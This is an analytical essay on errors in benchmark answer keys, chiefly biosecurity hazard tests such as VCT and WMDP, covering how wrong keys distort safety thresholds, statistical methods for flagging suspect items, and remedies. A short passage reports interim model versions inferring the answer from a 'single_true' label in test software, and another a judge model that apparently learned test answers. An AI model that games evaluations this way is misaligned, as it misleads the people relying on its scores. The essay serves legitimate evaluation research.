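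Wrong keys have causes other than difficulty. The worst figure in biology comes from fairly simple questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reviewed 100 questions in each subject. They found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions, including 33 with a wrong key, 14 that were unclear and four with more than one correct option.

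Many of the wrong keys were on easy points, such as the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that MMLU's makers introduced errors when they copied the questions from their sources, mainly a textbook on human virology. One of the faulty items includes a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Virology was an extreme case, and the estimated error rate for all of MMLU is 6.49%.

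Copying errors are much less worrying than errors of expertise, because anyone with the textbook can correct them. Even so, when several annotators judged whether the same questions contained errors, they agreed less in virology (a kappa of 0.67) than in college chemistry (0.95). If specialists disagree about textbook virology, they will probably disagree more about troubleshooting experiments that no textbook covers.

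MMLU is no longer a useful measure of leading models, but its virology questions show that a famous test can have an unreliable key. Researchers had used MMLU for years before anyone published these figures.

### No published audit of a hazard test

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the answer key of any hazard test. MMLU and HLE are not hazard tests, since MMLU's virology questions come from ordinary coursework and HLE excludes questions about weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), WMDP and developers' private sets have no figures comparable to FutureHouse's or Yale's. SecureBio dropped 43 VCT items in 2026, but it may have dropped some for reasons other than a wrong key.

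The closest available evidence is indirect. Justen (2025) compared many models on biology tests and found that scores on WMDP's biology questions levelled off below 100%. Wrong keys would have this effect, because correct answers to those items would be marked wrong, but so would ambiguous questions or gaps in knowledge that all the models share. There could also be more wrong keys than missed items, because models can match a wrong key that reflects a common mistake. Specialists would have to read the missed items to find out how many have wrong keys.

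It is hard to say whether the answer keys of hazard tests should have more or fewer errors than HLE's. HLE kept only questions that leading models failed, which selects for wrong keys more strongly than VCT's search test does, and VCT's contributors wrote about their own laboratory work. But virologists scored low on VCT, so their results provide little evidence that its key is correct.

The multiple-response format adds a problem of its own. An item with five statements has five small keys, and the whole item is unreliable if any of them is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the true-or-false judgements are indefensible and that these are scattered at random. The share of items with at least one such judgement is then

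1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

and with ten statements per item it is 26%. An author who is right about 97% of statements is doing well, yet the resulting test could have as many unreliable items as HLE's chemistry and biology questions. Errors would probably cluster in practice, because an author who misunderstands an experiment will misjudge several statements about it, and this would lower the share of affected items. An audit that recorded objections to individual statements would settle the point.

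A test's owner might respond by having a trusted specialist check a small random sample of the keys. This is worth doing, but finding no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share r of the keys is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is (1 − r)³⁰, which is still 5% when r is 9.5%. So an auditor who finds no errors in 30 items can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 10%. When an audit finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, which gives 3% for 100 items and 1% for 300.

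The calculation assumes that the specialist recognises every wrong key. If the specialist notices only half of them, finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of about 19%. Auditors do miss errors. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up set of programming tasks, yet Ansari and colleagues note that later audits of programming tests still found defects.

In a small test, checking a large fraction of the items helps, but it can still miss every error. OpenAI's private tacit-knowledge set has 60 questions. If four of the recorded answers were wrong, a specialist who checked a random 30 would miss all four about 6% of the time. For a set that small, it would make more sense to check every answer.

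WMDP would be the easiest hazard test to audit properly, because its questions are public and its makers have already removed the sensitive ones. Getting two blind expert answers to each of 300 randomly chosen biology questions would cost at most $12,000 at GPQA's rate of up to $20 per answer. That is about 6% of what WMDP cost to build. Settling disagreements would add to the cost, and the experts would need to work without AI models, because the audit would be trying to explain those models' scores.

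## What a wrong key does to a safety conclusion

If an audit finds that a fifth of a hazard test's keys are wrong, the developer still has to work out whether the score overstated or understated the model's knowledge. Usually the score understated it, because the model loses a mark when it gives the true answer to an item with a wrong key.

### How wrong keys lower a score

Let e be the key error rate and a the model's true accuracy, the share of items it really answers correctly. If the model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong keys, and never happens to give a wrong recorded answer, it earns marks only on the sound items:

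score = a(1 − e)

Suppose a test has 100 baking questions, 20 of them with wrong keys. A model with a true accuracy of 75% correctly answers 60 of the 80 questions with correct keys and 15 of the other 20. It gets no credit for those 15, so it scores 60%. If the developer treats any score up to 60% as reassuring, this model passes as safe, although a perfect key would have put it 15 points above the limit. Any other model with a true accuracy between 60% and 75% would also pass.

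Wrong keys also limit how high a correct model can score. With a fifth of the keys wrong, even a perfect model scores 80%, so no model could cross a threshold of 85% by answering correctly. OpenAI found a similar problem in SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity test in which models look for flaws in software. The public grading program could not accurately trace flaws to their causes, which created an "error ceiling", and OpenAI changed the grading.

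A model will match some wrong keys by chance. If the baking questions have four options and the 75% model spreads its mistakes evenly, it matches about 8% of the wrong keys, and its score rises from 60% to 61.7%. Chance matters even less on multiple-response items, where the model would have to repeat the key's mistake about one statement and match the key on all the others.

The formula probably overstates the loss for two other reasons. Some items count as key errors because they have two defensible answers, and a model that picks the one in the key is rightly marked correct. Wrong keys are also more common on hard items, which the model is less likely to answer correctly.

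### When wrong keys raise a score

A wrong key can also give a model a mark it hasn't earned. Let m be the share of wrong keys that the model matches, and b the share of those same items to which it gives the true answer. Then

score − true accuracy = e(m − b)

The score exaggerates the model's ability only if the model gives the recorded answer more often than the true one on the items with wrong keys. If the model repeats the author's mistake on 14 of the 20 faulty baking questions and gives the true answer on four, its score is 10 points too high.

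This can happen when the model and the author learned the same mistake. OpenAI had a related worry about a DNA-design test that it retired in September 2026. The test scored designs using another AI model's predictions, from BPNet, with no laboratory results to check them. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell a real improvement in biology from a model "simply mimicking mistakes" in BPNet's predictions.

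An audit can help expose a model that has seen the answer key. If 10% of the keys are wrong and a model scores 97%, it must have matched wrong answers on at least 7% of the items, either because it had seen the key or because it made the same mistakes as the key's author.

A leak may reveal only part of the answer key. In another test that OpenAI retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions inferred that only one did from the phrase "single_true" in a label in the test software. That cuts the number of possible answers from 32 to five. GPT-6 Astra itself still scored 0%, so a hint about the key doesn't always raise the score.

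The rubric for an open question may also be too lenient. If the rubric for the contaminated PCR doesn't fail responses that recommend more rounds of copying, a model could name contamination as the cause, recommend more copying anyway and get full marks. Such omissions are easy to make because the rubric's author has to foresee every serious mistake that a long response might contain. A rubric that requires a false statement has the opposite effect and penalises models that answer correctly.

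### Does comparison with experts cancel the problem?

A developer might reply that the raw score hardly matters, because experts took the same test and lost marks to the same wrong keys. On this view, a model that beats the experts is better than they are, whatever the error rate. Whether this is right matters because developers often take their thresholds from expert scores. OpenAI's threshold for VCT is 31%. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that this is rounded from 30.8%, the score of the virologist at the 78th percentile.

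The reply works if wrong keys lower the experts' and the model's scores by the same proportion. If experts have a true accuracy of 40% and the model 60%, a 20% error rate in the key lowers their scores to 32% and 48%. The model still scores one and a half times as high as the experts.

The gap between them does shrink, from 20 points to 16, and this distorts some comparisons. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* measures a model's progress beyond the experts as

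(model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

This is the fraction of the gap between the expert score and 100% that the model has closed. With a perfect key, the model would have closed 20/60, or 33%. With the faulty key, the result is 16/68, or 24%, because the formula uses 100% as the maximum score even though the key's errors put that score out of reach. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with 1 − e brings the result back to 33%, but this correction requires knowing the error rate e.

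The reply fails if the experts share the author's misconceptions. Suppose food chemists answer 40 of the 80 sound baking questions correctly. They learned from the same textbook as the author, so they also match 14 of the 20 wrong keys and score 54%. A model that gives the true answer to 65% of the questions in each group scores 52%, with all its marks coming from sound questions. The chemists answered at most 46 questions correctly and the model answered 65, yet the chemists scored two points higher. A developer who used their score as the threshold for expert level would conclude that the model had not reached it.

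A safety conclusion can also fail when a model's answer follows the literature and the key does not. Suppose new research shows that a traditional step in making yogurt is unnecessary, but the question's author and most dairy microbiologists still consider it essential. A model that has absorbed the new papers would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the microbiologists. But the model may also be mistaken. SecureBio's experts once caught GPT-5.5 misreading a publication, and it kept defending the false conclusion until they pointed out the error.

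Wrong keys can make a model look worse than experts when it is better. They can also make it look better when it is worse, but the size of a false lead is limited. If the model is no better than the experts on items with correct keys, its whole lead must come from wrong keys that it matches and they don't. The lead therefore can't be larger than the key error rate, and a model that is 30 points ahead on the same items must have some real advantage unless at least 30% of the keys are wrong.

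### What GPT-5.5's scores can show

In early April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. It ran its four knowledge tests on the later version. The model answered every question on VCT and MBCT, and refused 0.1% of questions on HPCT and 4.9% on WCB, so refusals account for very few of the marks it lost.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | Expert reference | Lead in points | True accuracy if 10% of keys are wrong | True accuracy if 20% of keys are wrong |
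|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 22.1% | 29.9 | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 31% | 33.7 | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 33% | 23.2 | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 14% | 39.2 | 59.1% | 66.5% |

The last two columns divide the score by 1 − e. The error rates of 10% and 20% are illustrations, since nobody has published a measured rate for any of these tests.

GPT-5.5 failed to match the key on 48% of VCT. If every key is right, the model got nearly half the test wrong. But the score is equally consistent with the model answering every item correctly and 48% of the keys being wrong, which nobody believes, and with everything in between. The score depends on both the model's error rate and the key's, so we can't calculate both from the score alone.

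Running the test again doesn't correct for a wrong key, because the key is wrong in every run. SecureBio gives margins of only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but these presumably reflect how much the score varied over ten or more runs, so they don't include error from wrong keys.

The WCB result suggests that the margins leave out other sources of variation too. SecureBio's April score for GPT-5.5 was 53.2%, give or take 0.6 points, but OpenAI's July card gives SecureBio's result for the same model as 59.7%, a difference of about ten times the stated margin. Excluding refusals would raise the April score only to about 56%. The rest of the difference might come from a different version of the model, or from a change to the rubric or the grader.

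The model's lead over the experts holds up even if some keys are wrong. Wrong keys could explain the whole lead only if they made up at least 23% of MBCT and 39% of WCB, and the model matched all of them while the experts matched none. These percentages are approximate because the experts answered only some of the items. Audits of ordinary science tests have found error rates as high as 23%, but a wrong key is often the question author's own mistake, and a model seems unlikely to reproduce such mistakes so reliably. SecureBio also reports that GPT-5.5 beat every individual expert on all four tests, except for one who had answered just two WCB questions.

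Some of SecureBio's evidence doesn't depend on an answer key. Three biologists with PhDs spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions of GPT-5.5 and judged the models' scientific reasoning strong and nuanced, apart from the misread paper. They could ask the models to explain their answers, which isn't possible in a test with a fixed key.

The scores are much weaker evidence of what GPT-5.5 doesn't know than of what it does. A reader can't conclude from a score of 52.0% that the model doesn't know half of practical virology, or that it would fail to help a novice half the time. If 20% of the HPCT keys are wrong, the model's true accuracy on that test could be about 81%.

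Later models have scored somewhat higher. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's best results for GPT-5.6 Sol were 53.5% on VCT, 60.0% on MBCT, 68.4% on HPCT and 68.3% on WCB. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but scored lower than Sol on HPCT (65.9%) and WCB (61.6%). Astra's figures exclude the questions it refused to answer.

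These results put only a loose limit on the number of wrong keys. If GPT-5.6 Sol never matched a wrong key on HPCT, at most about 32% of the keys are wrong. In Reflection AI's tests, the five best open models all scored between 60% and 61% on HPCT. Wrong keys could explain this plateau, as they could the one on WMDP's biology questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score suggests that gaps in the open models' knowledge are at least part of the cause.

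Astra scored 57.7% on SecureBio's revised version of VCT, which has 279 items, and almost exactly the same on the old version, which had 322. If SecureBio had only deleted 43 items with wrong keys, and Astra had matched none of those keys, its score would have risen to about 67%. But SecureBio must also have added or rewritten some items, because the number without an image rose from 101 to 107. Removing wrong keys could therefore have raised the score while harder new items lowered it. Still, the unchanged score provides no evidence that wrong keys had lowered Astra's score on the old version.

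### When a low score is the reassurance

Wrong keys do the most damage when a developer relies on a low score, because a score that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. A score that is too high may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

OpenAI uses both high and low scores. A model reaches its High level if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, and the company runs four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to decide. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the threshold on three of them, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The exception was the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, on which it scored 43.5% against a threshold of 54%. For a score s below a threshold T, the key error rate that would be enough to hide a model at the threshold is

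e = 1 − s/T

which comes to about 19% here. The experts who set the threshold might also have scored higher with a better key, in which case it would take more errors than that. Either way, nothing turns on this result, because the other three tests had already led OpenAI to apply the stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also guards against low scores caused by refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on the company's private tacit-knowledge test, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, which raised the score to 90.00%. This choice is cautious, and it also means that a wrong key can't lower the model's score on the questions it refused.

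The higher level, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical because it crossed none of the four thresholds, so at this level the reassurance comes from the low scores themselves. The answer keys for these tests are laboratory measurements, which don't depend on an author's opinion. But measurements contain random error, which lowers scores in much the same way as wrong keys do.

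One of the four tests asks the model to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will package themselves. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, and the threshold is 0.600. A standard formula in statistics relates the two kinds of correlation:

correlation with measurements = correlation with true values × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the measurements that reflects real differences between the viruses. If it were 77%, Astra's correlation with the true values would be 0.600, which is the threshold. This estimate is rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations and OpenAI uses rank correlation. OpenAI set the threshold provisionally with advice from experts, who may already have allowed for noise. Astra fell much further short on the other three tests, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this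 one. Repeating some of the measurements would still show how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

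## How disputed questions are found and settled

An item becomes disputed when qualified people reject its recorded answer or strong models give a different one. The key, the wording or the grading may be at fault, or the objection may be wrong, and each case needs a different remedy. Because experts are scarce, models can be used to flag the items most likely to be faulty for them to review. But a key revised to follow models' answers may end up recording those answers even where they are wrong.

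### What can be wrong with a disputed item

One question in HLE, the ordinary academic test, asks how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The recorded answer is one hour. The question writer relied on the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines, and explained in the rationale that immediate use is best practice but the written limit is one hour. FutureHouse, which audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions, read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, so the correct answer is "immediately". An independent expert agreed.

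If FutureHouse is right, the item's key is wrong. Phan and colleagues wanted every HLE question to have a solution that was "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and this one seems to qualify, since anyone can open the standard. Two careful readers still disagreed about what the standard requires, though a third can check the passage. FutureHouse also questioned an item about what adult snakeflies eat. In the rationale, the question writer mentions several papers that record them feeding on nectar, but FutureHouse could not find any such papers. The writer could settle that dispute by providing a single reference, which is a good reason to store references with the key.

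Wrong keys can also come from copying. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer traced one through several tests. A calculus problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the makers of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, turned the problem into a ten-option question, the key became 198.7 metres, although 209.1 was also an option. The makers of another test then copied the question with its wrong key.

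Ambiguous wording is a different fault, because the key may be right on one reading of the question. Land and Bikel give the example of a man who hires a horse-drawn carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If that means $30 for each later hour, he pays $75, which is the recorded answer. If it means the price doubles each hour, he pays $105, which is the answer most of the models gave. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a better mathematician could not settle the dispute, and the question needs a few more words to make the intended reading clear.

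An item may also have several defensible answers even though its wording is clear. In one mathematics question, two of the options are the same pair of coordinates, typed with and without a space, and the key accepts only one. Harder cases depend on judgement. In PubMedQA, an ordinary medical test, test-takers answer yes, no or maybe to whether the summary of a study supports a claim. If the study supports the claim with reservations, one doctor may choose "yes" and another "maybe".

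An outdated answer was right when the author wrote it. If a new edition of the pharmacy standard changed the limit for ampoules, even a correct key to the HLE question would become wrong unless the question named the edition. Such disputes are easy to settle once someone notices the date, but a test owner has to go back and check old answers.

Sometimes the key is correct and the grader has misread the response, for example by rejecting "a quarter of an hour" when the key is "15 minutes". Graders can also be too generous. *From Small to Large*, which tested models on medical questions, includes a response that mentioned DNA damage in general when the key specified breaks in both strands. An AI grader accepted it, and the expert who checked the grading called the case borderline. It makes sense to rule out grading errors first, because that only requires rereading the response.

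Plainly wrong keys seem to account for a minority of disputes. *From Small to Large* reports a medical audit in which 125 objections stood. The auditor, an AI model, classed 22 as wrong keys, 3 as outdated, 37 as having an equally defensible alternative and 63 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In at least four out of five cases, changing the key to another letter would not have been enough. Wrong keys were more common among objections to questions that all twelve models had missed (18 of 65) than among objections to questions on which the leading models had disagreed (4 of 60).

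### How models' results point to suspect items

An expert who rereads a test from beginning to end spends most of the time on sound items. Land and Bikel use models' results to put the most suspicious items first. They gave nearly 21,000 items from seven ordinary tests to 114 models, from small, weak ones to the strongest available. The tests include school mathematics, GPQA and comparisons of two or more written responses.

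On a hard item with a correct key, better models should match the key more often. On an item with a wrong key, they should match it less often, because they are better at finding the true answer. The method describes each item with a curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, and a, b, c and d describe the item. The floor c is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, perhaps 25% on a four-option item. The ceiling d is the probability that a very strong model matches it. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between c and d, and a sets how steep the curve is.

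The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove items that carry no information for the fit, mostly because every model gave the same answer. This leaves 19,164. Land and Bikel read separately the 27 items that every model had failed.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that bad keys do not distort the scale.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling set to one and once with it set to zero. The first curve climbs with ability and the second falls.
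4. Calculate how much better the falling curve explains the results than the climbing one. If the difference is positive, the item joins the queue for review, and the largest differences go to the front.

Suppose ten models answer the question about the stale loaf in a sealed bag, and the key wrongly says that the loaf dried out. Two of the five weaker models match the key, and none of the five stronger ones does. For simplicity, this example replaces each curve with two rates of matching the key, one for the weaker models and one for the stronger. If the rate is not allowed to fall as ability rises, the best fit is 20% for all ten models, and the probability of exactly these results is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or 0.7%. If it is allowed to fall, the best fit is 40% for the weaker models and zero for the stronger, and the probability is 0.4² × 0.6³, or 3.5%, about five times as high. Land and Bikel's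 score is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the number of models, or 0.16 here. They read every item that scored above 0.05, except those from GPQA.

Comparing the two forced curves ranks items more finely than the simpler approach of estimating the ceiling directly and looking for low values. Nearly two thirds of those estimates are almost exactly one, and 151 are almost exactly zero. Those 151 items tie as the most suspicious, so the estimates don't show which of them to read first.

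Of the first 200 items in the queue, 95% had wrong keys, excluding those where either answer was acceptable. Simply counting how many of the ten best models rejected each key gave 91.5%, so a test owner without a statistician could get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet.

The full queue contains 874 items, about 5% of the total. About 81% of them had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. An expert reading the queue would therefore find a fault in about four out of five items, compared with about one in fifteen when reading items at random. But more than 18,000 items are outside the queue, and 3% of that is about 550 faulty items, compared with roughly 700 in the queue. By these figures, over two fifths of the faulty items never reach the expert.

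The method is especially well suited to a hazard test because it needs only a grid recording which models matched the key on which items, so the owner could give the grid to an outside statistician without revealing any questions. SecureBio has already noticed that models' answers consistently differ from the key on a few VCT items. Those items are obvious candidates for review, though the pattern alone can't show whether the virologists or the models are wrong.

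Hazard tests would probably give less reliable queues than these ordinary tests. The share of wrong keys among the first 100 items was 98% with 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Reflection AI ran its hazard tests on 13 models, many of them close in ability. Strong models also miss about half of VCT, so a miss is weak evidence that a key is wrong. The evidence is stronger if several of them choose the same alternative set of statements. An item with five statements has 31 wrong sets, so models would rarely agree on one by chance, although a single tempting statement could lead them all to it.

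### Who decided that the keys were wrong?

Land and Bikel used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge which keys were wrong, because reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. For each item, GPT-5.4 received up to three arguments for the recorded answer and up to three for the strongest alternative, all written by other models. It then classed the key as correct, wrong, a matter of taste or uncertain. The 95% is therefore how often GPT-5.4 agreed with the strong models rather than with the key.

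Land and Bikel read the highest-scoring items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had identified many real failures but sometimes defended a key when either answer would have been acceptable. They also removed GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 and got almost exactly the same ranking. This shows that its own answers weren't driving the results, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the rest of the panel.

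The GPQA items are the closest to a hazard test, but Land and Bikel lacked experts to check them and assumed that every key was right. This assumption hardly affects the 95% figure, because only one GPQA item appears among the first 200. For the same reason, the figure comes almost entirely from material that a strong model or an educated reader can judge. Nobody has shown that the queue would be as accurate for practical virology.

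One of the six GPQA items in the queue shows how hard the judgement can be. Test-takers must choose which of four common mistakes in handling genetic data most often lead to hard-to-spot errors. The key lists two, while the strong models tend to choose three. An expert might defend the key, reject it, or object that nobody has counted how often each mistake leads to such errors, and the models' results would look the same in all three cases.

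In the medical audit, Claude Opus 5.5 objected to 136 of 612 keys. A second reviewer, also a model, was instructed to defend the published key but upheld 125 of these objections (92%). That is impressive if the reviewer could recognise a bad objection, but the instruction to defend the key would not have corrected any false belief that both reviews shared. *From Small to Large* therefore describes its listed questions as needing review.

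### Do keys drift towards what models believe?

Using models in this way can become circular. Models flag suspicious items, a model confirms the problem, and the owner changes the key to match the models' answer. New models, trained on much the same text, then score higher. After a few rounds, the test would measure how well a model agrees with other models.

Suppose a test has 100 items and the answer key is wrong on ten. The strong models all answer 93 items correctly and all give the same wrong answer on each of the other seven. On two of those seven, the key has that wrong answer too. The models therefore match 85 correct answers and two wrong ones in the key, and score 87%. On the 13 items where they disagree with the key, the key is wrong on eight and the models are wrong on five.

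If the owner adopts the models' answer on all 13, the revision corrects eight keys and introduces five new errors. The key error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but the models now score 100% although only 93% of their answers are correct. All seven errors are on items where the models' answers match the key, so another round of the same procedure would find none of them.

The usual reply is that models only flag keys for review and people decide whether to change them. Land and Bikel take this position, writing that a high score "identifies a review queue and not a relabeling". In the example, experts who always judged correctly would fix the eight wrong keys and keep the five sound ones, reducing the key error rate to 2%. Human review largely answers the objection, provided the experts form a view before they see the models' answer. An expert who first reads a fluent argument against the key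 is in much the same position as a GPQA validator who has just read the author's explanation.

Even perfect experts would not remove all the bias, because they review only the questions on which the models disagree with the key. They would correct the wrong keys that lower the models' scores but miss the two that raise them, so the models would score 95% after the corrections, two points too high. To find the remaining errors, experts also have to read questions on which the models and the key agree.

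*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert review of questions from an ordinary bioengineering test written by 22 research groups. After 21 models had answered the test's 380 multiple-choice questions, the team took the 20 that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. They shuffled the 40 together and sent them to experts in 17 groups, without revealing which were which.

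| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that at most three models answered correctly | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that every model answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The hard questions needed changes much more often, which supports using models' failures to decide which questions experts review. The reviewers blamed many of these failures on ambiguous phrasing, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer, rather than on a lack of specialist knowledge.

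The easy questions raise more concern about circularity. Experts wanted to revise a quarter of them, even though all 21 models had agreed with the key. The AI auditor of the medical questions checked 60 that every model had answered correctly and objected to none. The medical questions came from established exams and may have been better written, and some of the bioengineers' revisions may have been minor. Still, we would expect these results if a model rarely detects faults in questions where other models agree with the key.

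Ye and colleagues have not audited the other 340 questions in this way. If those needed changes only as often as the easy ones, about 85 more would need revision.

### Choosing a remedy

Reviewers need a rule for turning expert votes into a decision. In the bioengineering audit, experts requested a change in 22% of votes even on the questions that every model had answered. Ye and colleagues required at least three expert votes and two-thirds agreement, and they preferred repairing a question to removing it. That preference is useful when reviewers agree that a question is faulty but disagree on what to do about it. Seven of the 231 votes said only "revise or remove", and all seven concerned hard questions.

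With only three votes, a sound question can be disputed by chance. If each reviewer independently objected to 22% of sound questions, at least two of three reviewers would object to about 12% of them. With six reviewers, the same two-thirds threshold would require four objections, and only about 2% of sound questions would reach it. The median question had five votes, but the range was two to twelve, so at least one question fell short of the three-vote minimum.

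An owner can choose among five remedies, and the type of dispute usually suggests which.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Garbled or unanswerable questions | The test gets smaller and usually easier |
| Repair it | Ambiguous wording, copying errors, outdated answers | The new version needs fresh expert answers |
| Adjudicate | Disagreements about the science | It uses the scarcest experts, who may share a mistake |
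| Accept several answers | Equivalent phrasings, equally good options | Guessing becomes easier |
| Keep it and report the dispute | Questions that nobody can settle yet | The result is a range instead of one number |

Repairing a question preserves its author's work but in effect creates a new question. For example, if the carriage question were revised to say that each hour costs twice as much as the one before, $105 would be the only right answer, and earlier responses to the vaguer version would no longer count. Ye and colleagues have excluded 19 questions from scoring until experts revise them, and plan to restore them in a later release.

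In adjudication, a further expert or a panel hears both sides and decides. This works best if the adjudicator first answers the item blind and then reads the arguments without knowing which side wrote the key. Few people have permission to see hazardous items, which limits who can adjudicate them. Independence can be a problem even in open science. The team that coordinated *BioEVAL* also made the final decisions about its answer keys, which Ye and colleagues list among the study's limitations. They propose a standing panel from several institutions, with set procedures for contested items.

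Accepting several answers is the obvious remedy when two options are identical, but it is less suitable when the answers conflict in practice. If the key accepted both "one hour" and "immediately" for the ampoule, advice that one side considers unsafe would get full marks. On multiple-response items, the owner can instead stop scoring just the disputed statement. In a five-statement item, the other four statements still count, but there are 16 possible answers instead of 32, so a random guess is twice as likely to be right.

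When nobody can settle a dispute, reporting it is the most honest choice, and it can also save expert time. Suppose a model matches the key on 56 of 80 undisputed items and 4 of 20 disputed ones, for a score of 60%. Its score would be 56% if every dispute were settled against it and 76% if every one were settled in its favour. A developer whose threshold is 50% need not wait for the experts, because the model exceeds it either way. If the threshold is 65%, the conclusion depends on the disputed items, so an expert's next day is best spent on them.

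### Should disputed items be dropped?

Dropping a disputed question is the quickest remedy. A wrong key is worse than a missing question, since it takes marks away from models that know the answer. An ambiguous question adds noise and mainly measures whether the reader guessed the author's meaning. The owner doesn't need to rerun any models, because anyone with the question-by-question results can recalculate the scores. Ye and colleagues recalculated their scores this way after withholding all 21 questions that needed changes, which left 359.

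Dropping questions may also make little difference to comparisons between models. In the medical study, removing the 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's score by two to three percentage points. The ranking of the twelve models stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead.

Small score changes matter more for safety thresholds, because these are usually fixed numbers and a rise of a few points can put a model over one. The best model in *BioEVAL*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90% of the 359 remaining questions correctly. If it had missed all 16 hard questions that the team withheld, its score on the original 380 would have been about 86%. The higher figure is probably more accurate, but a developer who compares it with a threshold set on the original questions will be comparing results from two different tests. The experts' scores also need to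 be recalculated on the remaining questions.

The stronger argument against dropping every question on which experts disagree is that the test would then cover only settled knowledge. For example, if new research cast doubt on a traditional step in making yogurt, three dairy microbiologists might still defend the step while two reject it. A question about the step would fail a two-thirds agreement rule, even though it might be one of the few that distinguish a model that has understood the new research from one that repeats the textbook. The equivalent questions in a hazard test may matter most for Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

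The argument supports keeping the yogurt question, but not counting it in the total score before someone settles the answer. Until then, scores on it can't show which model understood the research, and using the majority's answer as the key would penalise the better model if the minority is right.

It seems best to drop items only when they are beyond repair, such as a medical question that refers to a missing picture. Scientific disagreements should go into a separate set that the owner reports apart from the main score and reviews when new evidence appears. In the meantime, experts can read how models argue about those questions. If a model explains why the traditional yogurt step is unnecessary and which experiment would prove it, that is evidence of its ability, even though its answer can't be scored against a key.

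Faulty items can also help reveal problems in how a model was trained. Land and Bikel looked at which models agreed with keys that were probably wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to judge other models' responses, agreed with 78% of them, while similar models agreed with about 38%. Its training data may have included the answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. The results don't show which, but a test owner who had deleted the faulty items would have had no warning of either. A hazard test's owner could keep a few items with keys known to be wrong in a private, unscored set for the same purpose.

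### What changed in VCT

SecureBio cut VCT from 322 items to 279 in 2026. Items with an image fell from 221 to 172, while items without one rose by six. At least 49 items must therefore have been removed or altered, more than the net loss of 43. That minimum assumes that six items stayed in the set but lost their image.

These totals do not show why SecureBio made the changes, so the 43 cannot be assumed to be wrong keys. An owner may withdraw an item because experts dispute it, but also because its picture is unclear, its answer has leaked or it has become too easy.

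A short record of changes would let outsiders interpret such a revision without revealing any questions. It could list how many questions the owner dropped, reworded or added, how many recorded answers changed, and the type of dispute behind each change. Ye and colleagues published roughly this much detail about their 40 questions.

The record should also include the experts' scores on the remaining items. The virologists' average of 22.1% and the 31% that OpenAI uses as a threshold are both based on the original set. If virologists had matched the key on only 5% of the 43 lost items, and the revision had changed nothing else, their average on the remaining 279 would be about 24.7%. No expert scores carry over to reworded or new items, so virologists would have to answer them before anyone could say what counts as expert performance on the revised test.

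## How the shortage of cleared experts limits scale and independence

Finding doubtful items takes fairly little effort, because models' results point to many of them. Settling each one requires someone who knows the answer and is allowed to read the question. For the most sensitive items, that person is a cleared expert, a specialist who has official permission or the test owner's trust to see hazardous or classified material. There seems to be no published count of such people, but simple arithmetic shows how quickly a small group of them can be used up.

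### Why so few people can check a key

The most obvious cause of the shortage is that very few people know the answers. One person in the expert baseline for World Class Biology (WCB), SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, answered only two of its 96 questions. If every validator could review only two questions, getting three reviews of each would take 144 people. Two questions are also too few to measure a person's accuracy well, since the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%.

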